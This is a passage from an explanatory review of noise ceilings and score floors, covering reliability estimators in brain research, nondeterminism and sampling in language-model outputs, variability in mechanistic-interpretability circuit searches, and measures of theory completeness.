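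Split-half reliability is the maximum share of variance a model can account for, as van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) explain in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* The maximum correlation is its square root, a step that is easy to forget because the reliability itself comes from a correlation. Anyone who takes 0.80 as the highest possible correlation will conclude that the model in the example is perfect, although it misses a fifth of the signal variance. The mistake matters more in noisier data. A reliability of 0.25 allows a correlation of 0.5, so leaving out the square root halves the ceiling. Van Bree and colleagues' survey of the literature suggests that this misreading is the most common interpretation of split-half ceilings.

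The same confusion can arise after a correct calculation. *TRIBE* (2025) presents a model that predicts fMRI responses across the whole brain. The noise ceiling was estimated from two films that each participant watched twice, and it includes the square root. Dividing the model's correlation by this ceiling gave an average of 0.54, which the paper describes as 54% of the explainable variance. But 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, and it has to be squared to give a share of variance, which is roughly 30%.

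### Other ways to estimate the ceiling

A split-half estimate depends on how the trials are divided, so researchers average over many random splits, but 20 trials already allow 92,378 of them. Schoppe and colleagues showed how to avoid splitting by measuring how much responses to the same stimulus vary across trials, which gives N = 4 in the example. The averaged response has a variance of 5, so S must be 5 − 4/4 = 4, and the reliability is again 4/5. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* uses this method to score a network that predicts how neurons respond to stimuli it did not see in training. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found in simulations that a similar calculation and the split-half method gave similar results under several kinds of noise.

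Both methods are unreliable when the signal is weak, because chance can make the estimated signal variance negative. Researchers then set it to zero, which raises the negative estimates but leaves the overly high ones unchanged, so the average ceiling is too high. An individual ceiling can still be too low. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, estimated ceilings from ten repeats of a test story, and in some voxels noise pushed the model's score above the voxel's estimated ceiling. Their brain maps show only voxels with a ceiling above 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% explainable variance.

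A score can also be misleading when the ceiling is right. An older measure, signal power explained, subtracts the variance of the model's errors from the variance of the response and divides the result by S. It has no lower limit, because the errors can vary more than the response when the prediction varies too much. Schoppe and colleagues compared it with the correlation divided by its ceiling, using recordings from ferret auditory cortex. Some models had clearly negative signal power explained even though, by the square of that ratio, they accounted for 20–30% of the explainable variance. In one experiment with 77 neurons, the average signal power explained was 15%, and replacing the negative values with zero would have raised it to over 19%.

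When the model has to predict a single response instead of an average, the ceiling is √[S / (S + N)], or 0.707 in the example, however many trials there are. The leave-one-out method estimates this ceiling by correlating each trial with the average of the others. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, for instance, reports ceilings from ten sentences that participants heard ten times, comparing the average of nine responses with the tenth. With the four trials of the worked example, leave-one-out gives 0.612, which is too low because the average of the other three trials still contains noise. Some researchers include the trial itself in the average. This gives 0.791, which is too high because the same noise is now on both sides of the comparison. Both figures approach 0.707 as the number of trials grows.

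In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced a method for extrapolating the noise ceiling to an unlimited number of people. They train a linear model to predict one person's response from the recordings of n other people, and repeat this for larger and larger groups. They then fit the curve c × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) to the scores, where τ sets how quickly the scores level off, and take its limit, c, as the ceiling. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, including Schrimpf, conclude that the curve levels off too soon and that the method does not account for the errors the linear model makes on new data. Both flaws lower the estimated ceiling, which may explain why encoding models often score above it.

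### Ceilings for categorical answers

When the response is a label, disagreement about the label takes the place of noise variance. Suppose a share p of people answer "yes" to an item. A model that must give one answer does best to give the more common one, and it will still disagree with a share min(p, 1 − p) of people. The lowest possible error rate is the average of this share over all items. If 90% of people say "yes" to one item and 60% to another, the lowest error rate over the two is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2, or 25%, so the ceiling on accuracy is 75%.

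*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates p by asking several people to label each item. With few labels per item, the estimated error rate is biased. If opinion is evenly divided and only two people answer, they will agree half the time and make the item look certain. The estimated error then averages 25% instead of the true 50%, so the estimated ceiling on accuracy is too high. Adding more items doesn't reduce the bias, because every new item has the same problem. More labels per item would help, but they are expensive. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives the example of CIFAR-10H, an image collection with only around 50 labels per image.

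*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) applied a categorical noise ceiling to seven theories of which facial movements express which emotion. Western and East Asian participants each labeled 2,400 animated faces. Models were scored by the area under the receiver-operating curve. For fear, this is the probability that a model rates a face labeled "fear" as more fearful than a face with another label, so guessing scores 0.5. The ceiling averaged 0.88 rather than a perfect 1 because participants often gave the same face different labels. The theories averaged 0.68, which is 36% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score and 47% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

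### When repeats are not true repeats

Estimating a ceiling from repeats requires assuming that every repeat evokes the same signal, that the noise is independent from one repeat to the next, and that anything that doesn't recur needs no explanation. All three assumptions become doubtful when the "repeats" are different people.

Even with one person, researchers can repeat the stimulus but not the state of the brain. In *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (2022), Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues base the noise ceiling estimate on the assumption that responses stay the same, apart from noise, when the experiment is repeated. But attention drifts, and a picture may evoke a different response once it is familiar. *Deep Recurrent Encoder* (2021) describes a model whose inputs included the brain's activity before each stimulus. Each person was shown each sentence only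 once, and showing a sentence again would not have reproduced the brain activity that preceded it.

Stories and films make the problem worse, since someone who hears a story twice already knows the ending. For this reason, *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) used other listeners' responses in place of repeats. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), no participant saw any stimulus more than once, so the ceiling again had to come from comparing people.

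But people's brains differ in anatomy and organization, and the same location can respond to different things in different people. Maier and colleagues treat each response as a weighted mixture of underlying signals that the stimulus evokes in everyone. If the weights differ between people, their responses will disagree even in noiseless recordings, and the estimators will count the disagreement as noise.

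Suppose each person's signal has variance 4, of which 2 is common to everyone and 2 is specific to that person, and the noise variance is 4. A separate model for each person could reach a correlation of √(4/8), or 0.707. Leave-one-out with a very large group compares each person with the common part only, so it estimates the ceiling at 0.5. A model that correlates at 0.6 would then exceed the estimated ceiling, even though 0.707 is possible. Recruiting more people won't fix this, because the average of the others never contains the signal specific to the person left out.

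Maier and colleagues derived how each estimator behaves in long recordings and checked the results on simulated data with a known ceiling.

| Estimator | Score it applies to | Same signal on every repeat | Signal differs between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Average response | Accurate if noise levels are equal | Too low, less so with more repeats |
| Across-trial variance | Average response | Accurate | Too low, less so with more repeats |
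| Leave-one-out | Single response | Too low, less so with more repeats | Too low even with many repeats |
| Average includes the trial | Single response | Usually too high, less so with more repeats | Too low with many repeats |
| Extrapolation | Single response | Too low | Too low in practice |

Including the trial in the average is especially risky because some researchers use the result as an upper limit, yet in the simulations with varying signals it fell below the true ceiling from about eight repeats onward. Prediction from other people's recordings could in principle reach the true ceiling, because a linear model can recombine their signals to match a new person. In the simulations it stayed far below the ceiling because the recordings were too short to fit so many weights reliably.

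The researchers also examined real recordings, including fMRI from 16 people who watched the same 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock*. The estimates changed with the number of people much as they did in the simulations, but the true ceiling is still unknown. For average responses, it could lie anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1. When only a lower limit on the ceiling is known, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by that limit, capped at 1. In the example with partly shared signals, a model that correlates at 0.40 would get a range of 0.40 to 0.80. The correct ratio is 0.40 / 0.707, or 0.57.

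### When the noise recurs

The ceiling comes out too high if some of the noise is the same on every repeat, as it can be when the scanner drifts slowly and takes the same course each time. If 1 of the 4 units of noise variance in the original four-trial example recurs identically, the estimators will include it in the signal and give S = 5 and N = 3, for a reliability of 5/5.75, or 0.87. The true figure is 4/5.75, or 0.70. A perfect model of the stimulus would then appear to explain only 80% of the explainable variance, and its builders might search for a mechanism that does not exist. Filtering out slow drifts before the analysis removes much of this noise.

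Some disturbances in a recording recur because the stimulus causes them. If viewers' hearts beat faster at the same moment in a film, the effect on the recording isn't a neural response. Maier and colleagues still count it as signal, because a model of the film could predict it. Even when the noise ceiling is high, then, some of the signal below it may not be brain activity.

Drift in one person's scan is unlikely to recur in another's. But when people serve as repeats, the noise also includes each person's differences from the group, and similar people differ from it in similar ways. Snoek and colleagues found that the published theories predicted Western participants' labels for disgust, fear and surprise better than East Asian participants'. After the researchers adapted the theories to each culture, they found no significant differences of this kind. Two participants from one culture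 are therefore not independent repeats. Their culture's shared habits will be treated as signal if a study recruits only from that culture, but some will be treated as noise if the group is mixed.

### When the variation needs explaining

*Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* introduces its ceiling with the words "Assuming neural variability is purely noise". This assumption is harmless if the only question is how the stimulus drives the response. But when a response changes with attention, that variability has a cause, and a model given a measure of attention as well as the stimulus could exceed a ceiling that applies only to models given the stimulus alone.

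Differences between people are an even clearer case. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* lists them as part of measurement noise, alongside noise from the scanner. A survey, *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), describes them more carefully as variation that a model cannot predict without measurements from the individual. Snoek and colleagues' ceiling of 0.88 likewise applies to models that ignore who is looking at the face. They found that culture explains part of the variation above it and suggest age, sex and personality as other possible causes. Spearman and Brown treated differences between people as the signal. Their formula works equally well either way, so the researcher has to decide what counts as noise.

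What counts as signal depends on the purpose of the model. If the model is meant to predict each person's recordings, Maier and colleagues count everything reproducible in that person as signal. If it is meant to test whether a model resembles human brains in general, they would count only the signals that most people share, which lowers the ceiling. In the example where half of each person's signal is shared, the ceiling is 0.707 for a model fitted to the individual and 0.5 for a model of what people have in common. Leave-one-out underestimates the first ceiling but gives the second correctly.

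*Statistical inference on representational geometries* deals with models that predict which stimuli should evoke similar patterns of activity, with the same prediction for everyone. The upper limit on the noise ceiling is the score of the single prediction that best fits all the participants. For the lower limit, the researchers find the best prediction without one participant's data and test it on that participant. A model close enough to the ceiling cannot be statistically rejected, but it may still be wrong in ways that only more data would reveal.

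## Noise and mistakes in a neural network

A simple argument suggests that a neural network, unlike a brain, needs no allowance for noise. Noise is whatever varies when the same input is repeated. A trained network computes a fixed function, so identical inputs produce identical output probabilities. The noise variance N in the ceiling formula is therefore 0, and the highest possible correlation is √[S / (S + 0)] = 1. By this argument, noise can't account for any of the 13% of the average logit difference that Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task leaves unexplained.

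The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise needs qualifying. A network is mathematically a fixed function, but computers round numbers as they calculate it. "Identical input" is also ambiguous, because researchers sometimes treat reworded prompts or retrained networks as repeats. Some researchers call behavior noise even when it recurs exactly, because they see no pattern in it worth explaining.

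### Rounding and server load

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for every token, so a different order of addition gives slightly different logits.

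*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the order of additions varies because graphics processors (GPUs) run many operations in parallel and don't always schedule them the same way. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab disagree. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. They attribute most of the variation to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests affects how the software splits up its sums.

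If this is right, the function is still fixed, but one of its inputs is how busy the server is, which users can't see. A true repeat would need the same prompt in the same batch on the same hardware and software. The output probabilities would then be identical, and the ceiling would be exactly 1.

The ceiling can be much lower for someone who repeats only the prompt. The researchers asked a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. They still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

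The most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times, so no single prediction of the whole text could have matched more than 7.8% of the responses. At the 103rd token, the best prediction would have been right 99.2% of the time. The maximum accuracy is so much lower for the whole text because each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. Once two texts differ, the model is responding to different inputs, and most of the later differences are ordinary responses to those inputs.

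Yuan and colleagues measured how much models' output depends on numerical precision. They ran four models on the same problems with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, again always choosing the most probable token. One model's responses diverged between setups on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% with the more precise 32-bit format. On a harder test with only 30 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation across setups of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format.

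Rounding can change the chosen word even when the changes in probability are small. In one example, the two leading candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another setup, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. The logit difference between the two words shifted by only about 0.12, and the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities was about 0.002. Rounding therefore has little effect when researchers score an explanation on probabilities. The effect is larger when they score it on chosen words, and largest when they compare long texts.

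Setting a random seed makes a computer repeat the same sequence of random choices, but it doesn't solve the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, while reproducible arithmetic requires software that gives the same result regardless of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this option to SGLang, a program for running language models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the approach to different types of GPU by making the order of addition depend only on the size and shape of the calculation. Researchers who run a model themselves can therefore reach a ceiling of 1 or come very close to it.

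### Sampled answers

Most users see only tokens that software draws at random according to the model's probabilities, and these draws can differ from run to run. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The best guess is A, which matches a sampled answer 90% of the time. Two samples from the model agree if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

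Comparing sampled answers can rank explanations in the wrong order. Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time and B the rest. A perfect copy of the model, sampled once, would match its answer only 82% of the time, while a trivial explanation that always predicts A would match it 90% of the time. The agreement between two runs is therefore too low a ceiling for how well an explanation can match the model.

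Scoring the explanation's probabilities avoids this reversal. If the explanation gives A a probability of q, its average loss against the sampled answers is

average loss = −0.9 × ln(q) − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, the model's own probability, and grows without limit as q approaches 1. Its minimum is 0.325 because nothing can predict which answer the next draw will produce. Researchers can instead test an explanation of the probabilities themselves by comparing q directly with the model's 0.9, in which case a perfect explanation has a KL divergence of 0.

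Sampling noise limits how closely even a perfect explanation's predictions can correlate with a model's recorded answers. Suppose the model answers A with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, and researchers record A as 1 and B as 0. The probabilities have a variance of 0.16 across prompts, which is the signal, and random sampling adds a noise variance of 0.09 to each answer. The highest possible correlation, called the noise ceiling, is therefore √(0.16 / 0.25), or 0.80, with one sample per prompt. Averaging 16 samples per prompt raises it to 0.98. Researchers can remove the sampling noise entirely by reading the probability directly from the model, which takes only one run per prompt.

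That shortcut fails when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of each answer then depends on the reasoning, which is randomly sampled. To estimate the overall probability, researchers have to run the model on the same prompt many times, much as neuroscientists repeat a stimulus.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used repeats in this way to study how language models answer survey questions in the role of a described person. They built 14,000 descriptions, or personas, each from 31 attributes of a real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked models the same 15 attitude questions that the participants had answered. They then used regression to predict the models' answers from the attributes. This explanation is behavioral, not mechanistic, but it raises the same question of how much of the unexplained part is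 noise.

The researchers expressed each variance as a multiple of the variance in the human answers. GPT-5-mini's answers had a variance of 0.615, of which the regression left 0.147 unexplained. To see how much of that was random, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 of the personas and asked each question three times in separate conversations. The variance between runs was 0.098, about two thirds of the unexplained variance. This share ranged from 55% to 75% depending on the question.

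Suchecki and Florès warn that subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough estimate, because the two come from different samples and methods. The remaining 0.049 may include effects of the persona that the regression missed, such as attributes that matter only in combination, but it may also reflect differences between the samples.

The researchers' reliability estimates lead to a similar conclusion. On average, 82.5% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers was stable across runs, so no explanation based on the persona could account for more than that. The regression explained 73% of the variance in new answers. After the researchers divided each question's figure by that question's reliability, the average rose to 88%. Ignoring the noise would make the regression seem to miss more than a quarter of the explainable variance, when it missed about an eighth.

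A model's answers can agree often between runs and still have low reliability. When asked how interested it was in politics, GPT-5-mini gave identical answers in 92% of paired runs, the highest figure for any question, but these answers also had the lowest reliability, 0.645. It answered "Quite interested" for almost 89% of personas, so paired answers usually matched regardless of persona. Because answers varied little between personas, random changes made up over a third of the total variance.

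### Reworded prompts and retrained networks

A paraphrase is a different input, so a change in the network's response to it isn't noise. But researchers who want to explain how a network handles a task regardless of the wording would treat paraphrases as repeats and average over the wording. Suppose a network's logit difference has a variance of 4 between questions with different meanings and 1 between different wordings of the same question. An explanation that uses only the meaning can reach a correlation of at most √(4/5), or 0.894, with the responses to single prompts. If it also uses the wording, the maximum is 1.

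The ceiling is lower because information is withheld from the explanation. It resembles the ceiling for brain models that ignore differences between people. Wording may also determine which mechanism the network uses, as Wu and colleagues found when different templates triggered different circuits. In one experiment, they took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and tried to use it to push the model toward plural verbs on another, but the model favored singular verbs.

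Wu and colleagues also tested whether networks with very few nonzero weights would use one circuit for every template. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these networks, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that the networks had to reuse the same few parts. In their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Wu and colleagues call it "impossible" to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, but in the paper itself they write more cautiously that this "may be challenging". The experiments support the cautious version, since they covered a limited number of tasks, templates and small models.

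Copies of a network trained the same way from different random starting numbers are repeats in a looser sense. Each copy computes a fixed function, so an explanation of that copy could in principle account for 100% of its behavior. An explanation meant to cover every copy can't predict what is peculiar to one of them.

How much the differences between training runs limit a shared explanation depends on what it has to predict. He, Wu and colleagues compared two training runs with accuracies of 99% and 97%. If both were tested on the same questions, they gave the same answer to at least 96% of them, so one account of their answers could cover both almost completely. But the runs needed different numbers of components, so no single list of components could describe both.

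A description of what the components do may apply more widely than a list of which components do it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at successive stages of training in Pythia language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. On the indirect-object task, the heads that did each job sometimes changed during training, but the overall procedure stayed the same, and it was similar in models of very different sizes.

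The match was imperfect because heads that suppress repeated names lower the correct name's logit in GPT-2 small but mostly lower the wrong name's logit in the Pythia models, which helps with the task. Tigges and colleagues also required each circuit to recover only 80% of the model's performance, so they could have missed changes in the rest of the mechanism. Later stages of one training run are not independent copies, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about retraining than comparing runs with different starting points.

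### Variation in the search for a circuit

Most automatic searches estimate how much each connection matters on a sample of prompts, average the estimates, and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. Repeating the search on the same network and task with a new sample of prompts can therefore change the explanation, even if the network's output never changes. The ceiling on the circuit's faithfulness remains 1, because the researchers' estimate varies while the behavior they want to explain stays the same.

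Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for the family of methods that includes edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by replacing the signal on one connection at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its average. When they used a fast gradient-based approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the approximation added error.

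They then repeated the whole search on three language models and measured the overlap between circuits as a share of all the connections in either. They also calculated the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the network's.

| How the prompts changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts answered differently from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
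| Newly generated | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. This may be because a sample drawn with repeats omits about a third of the original prompts, so each search has less variety. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. The error rates are harder to compare because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, the task on which the circuits in one model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had their highest error rates.

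Some of this instability comes from how the search calculates importance. EAP-IG changes the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps, then multiplies the total change in a connection's signal by the average gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to that signal. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step and adds up the results.

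Suppose a signal stays constant in the first half of the process, when the gradient is 5, and rises by 2 in the second half, when the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, so it gives the connection a score of 2 × 3, or 6. CEAP multiplies the change in each half by the gradient in that half, which gives 0 × 5 + 2 × 1, or 2. This is how much the signal changed the output. CEAP reduced the disagreement between Wu and colleagues' four samples of prompts. Its circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, so it didn't gain stability by choosing connections irrelevant to the task.

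Larger samples make the average scores more stable. But if the network uses different circuits for different prompt templates, an average across those templates may not describe its mechanism on any of them.

The output may also change when the same circuit is tested on the same prompt with new random replacement signals for everything outside the circuit. This variation shouldn't lower the ceiling, because the choice of replacement wouldn't matter if the omitted parts carried nothing relevant. It is a sign that the omitted parts affect the output, either because they belong to the mechanism or because their replacements distort what later components compute.

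Changing the type of replacement can lead to a very different explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues searched for a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. One search used average signals as replacements and found 28 connections. Another used signals from corrupted prompts, and also took the median score across prompts instead of the sum. It found 10 connections, only three of which were in the first circuit. The circuits' outputs differed from the network's on 19% and 20% of prompts, too similar a result to favor either circuit.

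Méloux and colleagues could compute exact scores only for one small model and one task. Their measure of overlap also gives every connection equal weight, so a few important connections might still appear in nearly every circuit while the minor ones vary.

Scores also vary from prompt to prompt, but repeating the test gives the same variation. Wu and colleagues studied it by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and a perfect 1. On one prompt for subject-verb agreement, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 when they added more. The network's preference barely changed between the singular and plural versions of that prompt, so calculating the score meant dividing an ordinary error by almost zero. Prompts with extreme scores tended to have smaller absolute errors than other prompts.

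Division by small numbers is only part of the reason. When the network's preference is weak, its most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the minor ones contribute about the same, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely harmless and recommend a more lenient standard for prompts on which the behavior is weak.

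### Should an explanation account for noise that recurs?

A network with random, untrained weights shows why some researchers reject the definition of noise as whatever fails to recur. Its output for any given prompt is meaningless but the same every time. By that definition the network contains no noise, so a complete explanation would have to reproduce all of its arbitrary outputs. *Causal scrubbing* uses this example to defend its choice of average loss as a measure. Saying that an untrained network's outputs are unrelated to the correct answers is enough to explain why it performs badly on average.

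The researchers apply the same reasoning to the small errors that interference causes in trained networks when several features share the same neurons. They rewrite the network's computation as a sum of separate features and an error term, and explain only the features. To test the explanation, they replace each input's error term with the one from another, randomly chosen input. The errors then occur on the wrong inputs, but their average effect on the loss is about the same.

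The researchers point out that this works only if the errors have no structure. Suppose interference randomly adds 1 or −1 to an answer, and a later component cancels half of it. This leaves an error of size 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. If the test takes the interference and the correction from different inputs, they partly cancel half the time and reinforce each other the other half, which raises the average squared error to 1.25. The explanation fails, as it should, because it omits the correction.

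But researchers can avoid that failure by treating the interference and its correction as a single error term. The test then takes both from the same input, so the average squared error remains 0.25 and the explanation passes even though it omits the correcting component. The main objection to relying on average loss is that, besides letting researchers leave out patternless interference, it can also let them leave out a real mechanism.

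An explanation's errors can also cancel out when averaged, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows with artificial examples. Comparing outputs on each input would expose these errors. In the interference example, this comparison would reveal a mismatch on half the inputs, but not whether a mechanism caused it. Researchers can reasonably leave patternless behavior unexplained, but they first need evidence that it has no pattern.

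### Why mistakes belong to the behavior

A mistake is noise only if it doesn't recur. On one prompt, GPT-2 small wrongly chooses "Courtney" over "Sara", and it will do so every time it processes that prompt. Its weights produce this error just as they would produce a correct answer, so an explanation has to account for it.

A model's internal computation can also reveal that the model is making a mistake. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026; first published 2025) studied the steps that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes when it solves a problem. They replaced the model's MLP layers with more interpretable approximations. For each step, they then drew an attribution graph, which maps which internal features influenced one another and the output. They trained a classifier to recognize faulty steps from properties of the graph,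 such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

The table gives the probability that a method rates a faulty step as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The other methods used the model's output probabilities or simpler summaries of its internal signals.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier trained on a different task |
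|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 76% | 70% at best |
| True-or-false logic | 76% | 59% | 62% at best |
| Grade-school word problems | 70% | 63% | 57% at best |

The graphs were much better than the output probabilities for detecting faulty steps, which would be unlikely if those steps came only from unlucky random draws. A classifier trained on one task did much worse on another (last column), which suggests that mistakes in different tasks have different internal causes. Even for arithmetic, though, a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps also flagged 37% of the correct ones. Many faulty steps had graphs that closely resembled those of correct steps.

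Zhao and colleagues traced one mistake to a single feature. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. In the graph for the faulty step, a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are individual cases in a modified model, but they show that researchers can sometimes find and change the cause of a mistake.

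Scoring an explanation against the correct answers doesn't show whether it covers the causes of the network's mistakes. Suppose a network and its explanation are each right on 90% of prompts with two possible answers. They agree on every prompt if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if their mistakes never overlap. The explanation's accuracy is 90% either way, even though in the second case it reproduces none of the network's mistakes and adds an equal number of its own.

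An explanation can improve its score on a loss-based measure by mispredicting the network's output. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 and the explanation gives it 0.9. The explanation's loss is 0.11, far lower than the network's 2.30, so this prompt raises the share of loss recovered. But the KL divergence from the network's probabilities is large, at 1.76.

Comparing an explanation's answers with the network's own is better but can still hide the problem when mistakes are rare. Only 0.2% of the logic steps in Zhao and colleagues' data were faulty. An explanation of a flawless reasoner would be right about 99.8% of the steps but account for none of the mistakes. To detect this, researchers have to report agreement on the network's mistakes separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for the indirect-object circuit.

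## Setting a floor and a ceiling for a circuit's score

A ceiling is the best score possible for any explanation with the same permitted information, size and vocabulary (the kinds of parts it may contain, such as attention heads or connections). The noise ceiling is one case of this limit. It is 1 when a network's output is fully reproducible, but a small circuit may still be unable to score 1. For example, a circuit with 24 connections can use only the information that travels along them, however well researchers choose them.

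Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior. A score of 80% would be close to the best possible if no circuit of that size could exceed 82%, but it would be worth little if random circuits of that size usually scored 75%. Judging a score therefore requires both a ceiling, the highest score a circuit of that size can reach, and a floor, the score a trivial explanation reaches. Economists and sociologists have dealt with the same problem in predicting human behavior.

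### The completeness of a theory

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory's predictions with the best predictions anyone could make from the same inputs. The error of those best predictions is the irreducible error. It is above zero whenever people respond differently to the same input. A theory's completeness is the reduction in error it achieves, compared with a naive rule, divided by the largest reduction possible:

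completeness = [error(naive rule) − error(theory)] / [error(naive rule) − irreducible error]

The researchers estimate the irreducible error with a lookup table, which predicts each person's response to an input by averaging other people's responses to the same input. This works only if the data contain many responses to each input.

In one data set, 179 students valued 50 lotteries by stating the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each one. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout. Errors are mean squared differences between the predicted and stated values.

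| Prediction | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory allows for people treating gains and losses differently and giving probabilities too much or too little weight. It reduces the error by 36.43, and the lookup table reduces it by 38.23, so the theory is 95% complete. If the benchmark were perfect prediction, the theory would score only 35%, the share of the naive rule's error that it removes. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between people, which no theory can predict from the prizes and probabilities alone. In a later test, the researchers sorted people into three groups by how they valued a few other lotteries. With this information, the lookup table's error was 55.45.

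Theories of how people imitate coin flips are much less complete. Fudenberg and colleagues collected 21,975 invented sequences of eight flips and predicted the last flip from the first seven. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gave an error of 0.25. The better of two theories reduced it to 0.2492 and the lookup table to 0.2441, so the theory was only 14% complete and missed much of the predictable structure in the first seven flips.

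High completeness doesn't prove that a theory is right. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may score well because its formula is flexible enough to fit many patterns of response.

### Irreducible error and learning error

A lookup table is no use when almost every input is unique. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) examined a competition to predict children's school grades at age 15. Hundreds of researchers had 12,942 pieces of survey data about each child, collected between birth and age 9, and could train their algorithms on 2,121 children. The best algorithm explained 19% of the variance in grades among children it had not seen.

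Lundberg and colleagues divide the error of such predictions into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between children whose survey data are identical. Learning error is the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average for such children. One boy had a grade average of 1.75, far below the predicted 3.15. He had done well at an online school while working in the family dining room, but that term he moved to the basement, where he often played video games. The move came after the last survey the algorithm could use, so it contributed to the irreducible error.

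Data on more children would reduce only the learning error. Asking more questions about each child would lower the irreducible error, but it could increase the learning error, because the algorithm would have many more combinations of answers to learn about. The researchers don't estimate how much of the unexplained 81% comes from each kind of error.

The same uncertainty arises when a circuit scores poorly. Perhaps no circuit of that size could do better, which corresponds to irreducible error, or perhaps the search missed a better circuit, which corresponds to learning error.

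### Floors and ceilings for probes

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some quantity, the target, from a network's internal signals. If the probe succeeds, they often conclude that the network represents that quantity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that the target may be easy to predict from superficial features of the input. To check this, the researcher chooses a restricted part of the input and calculates how well it predicts the target:

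floor = 1 − (average variance of the target when the restricted input is known) / (total variance of the target)

ceiling = 1 − (average variance of the target when the full input is known) / (total variance of the target)

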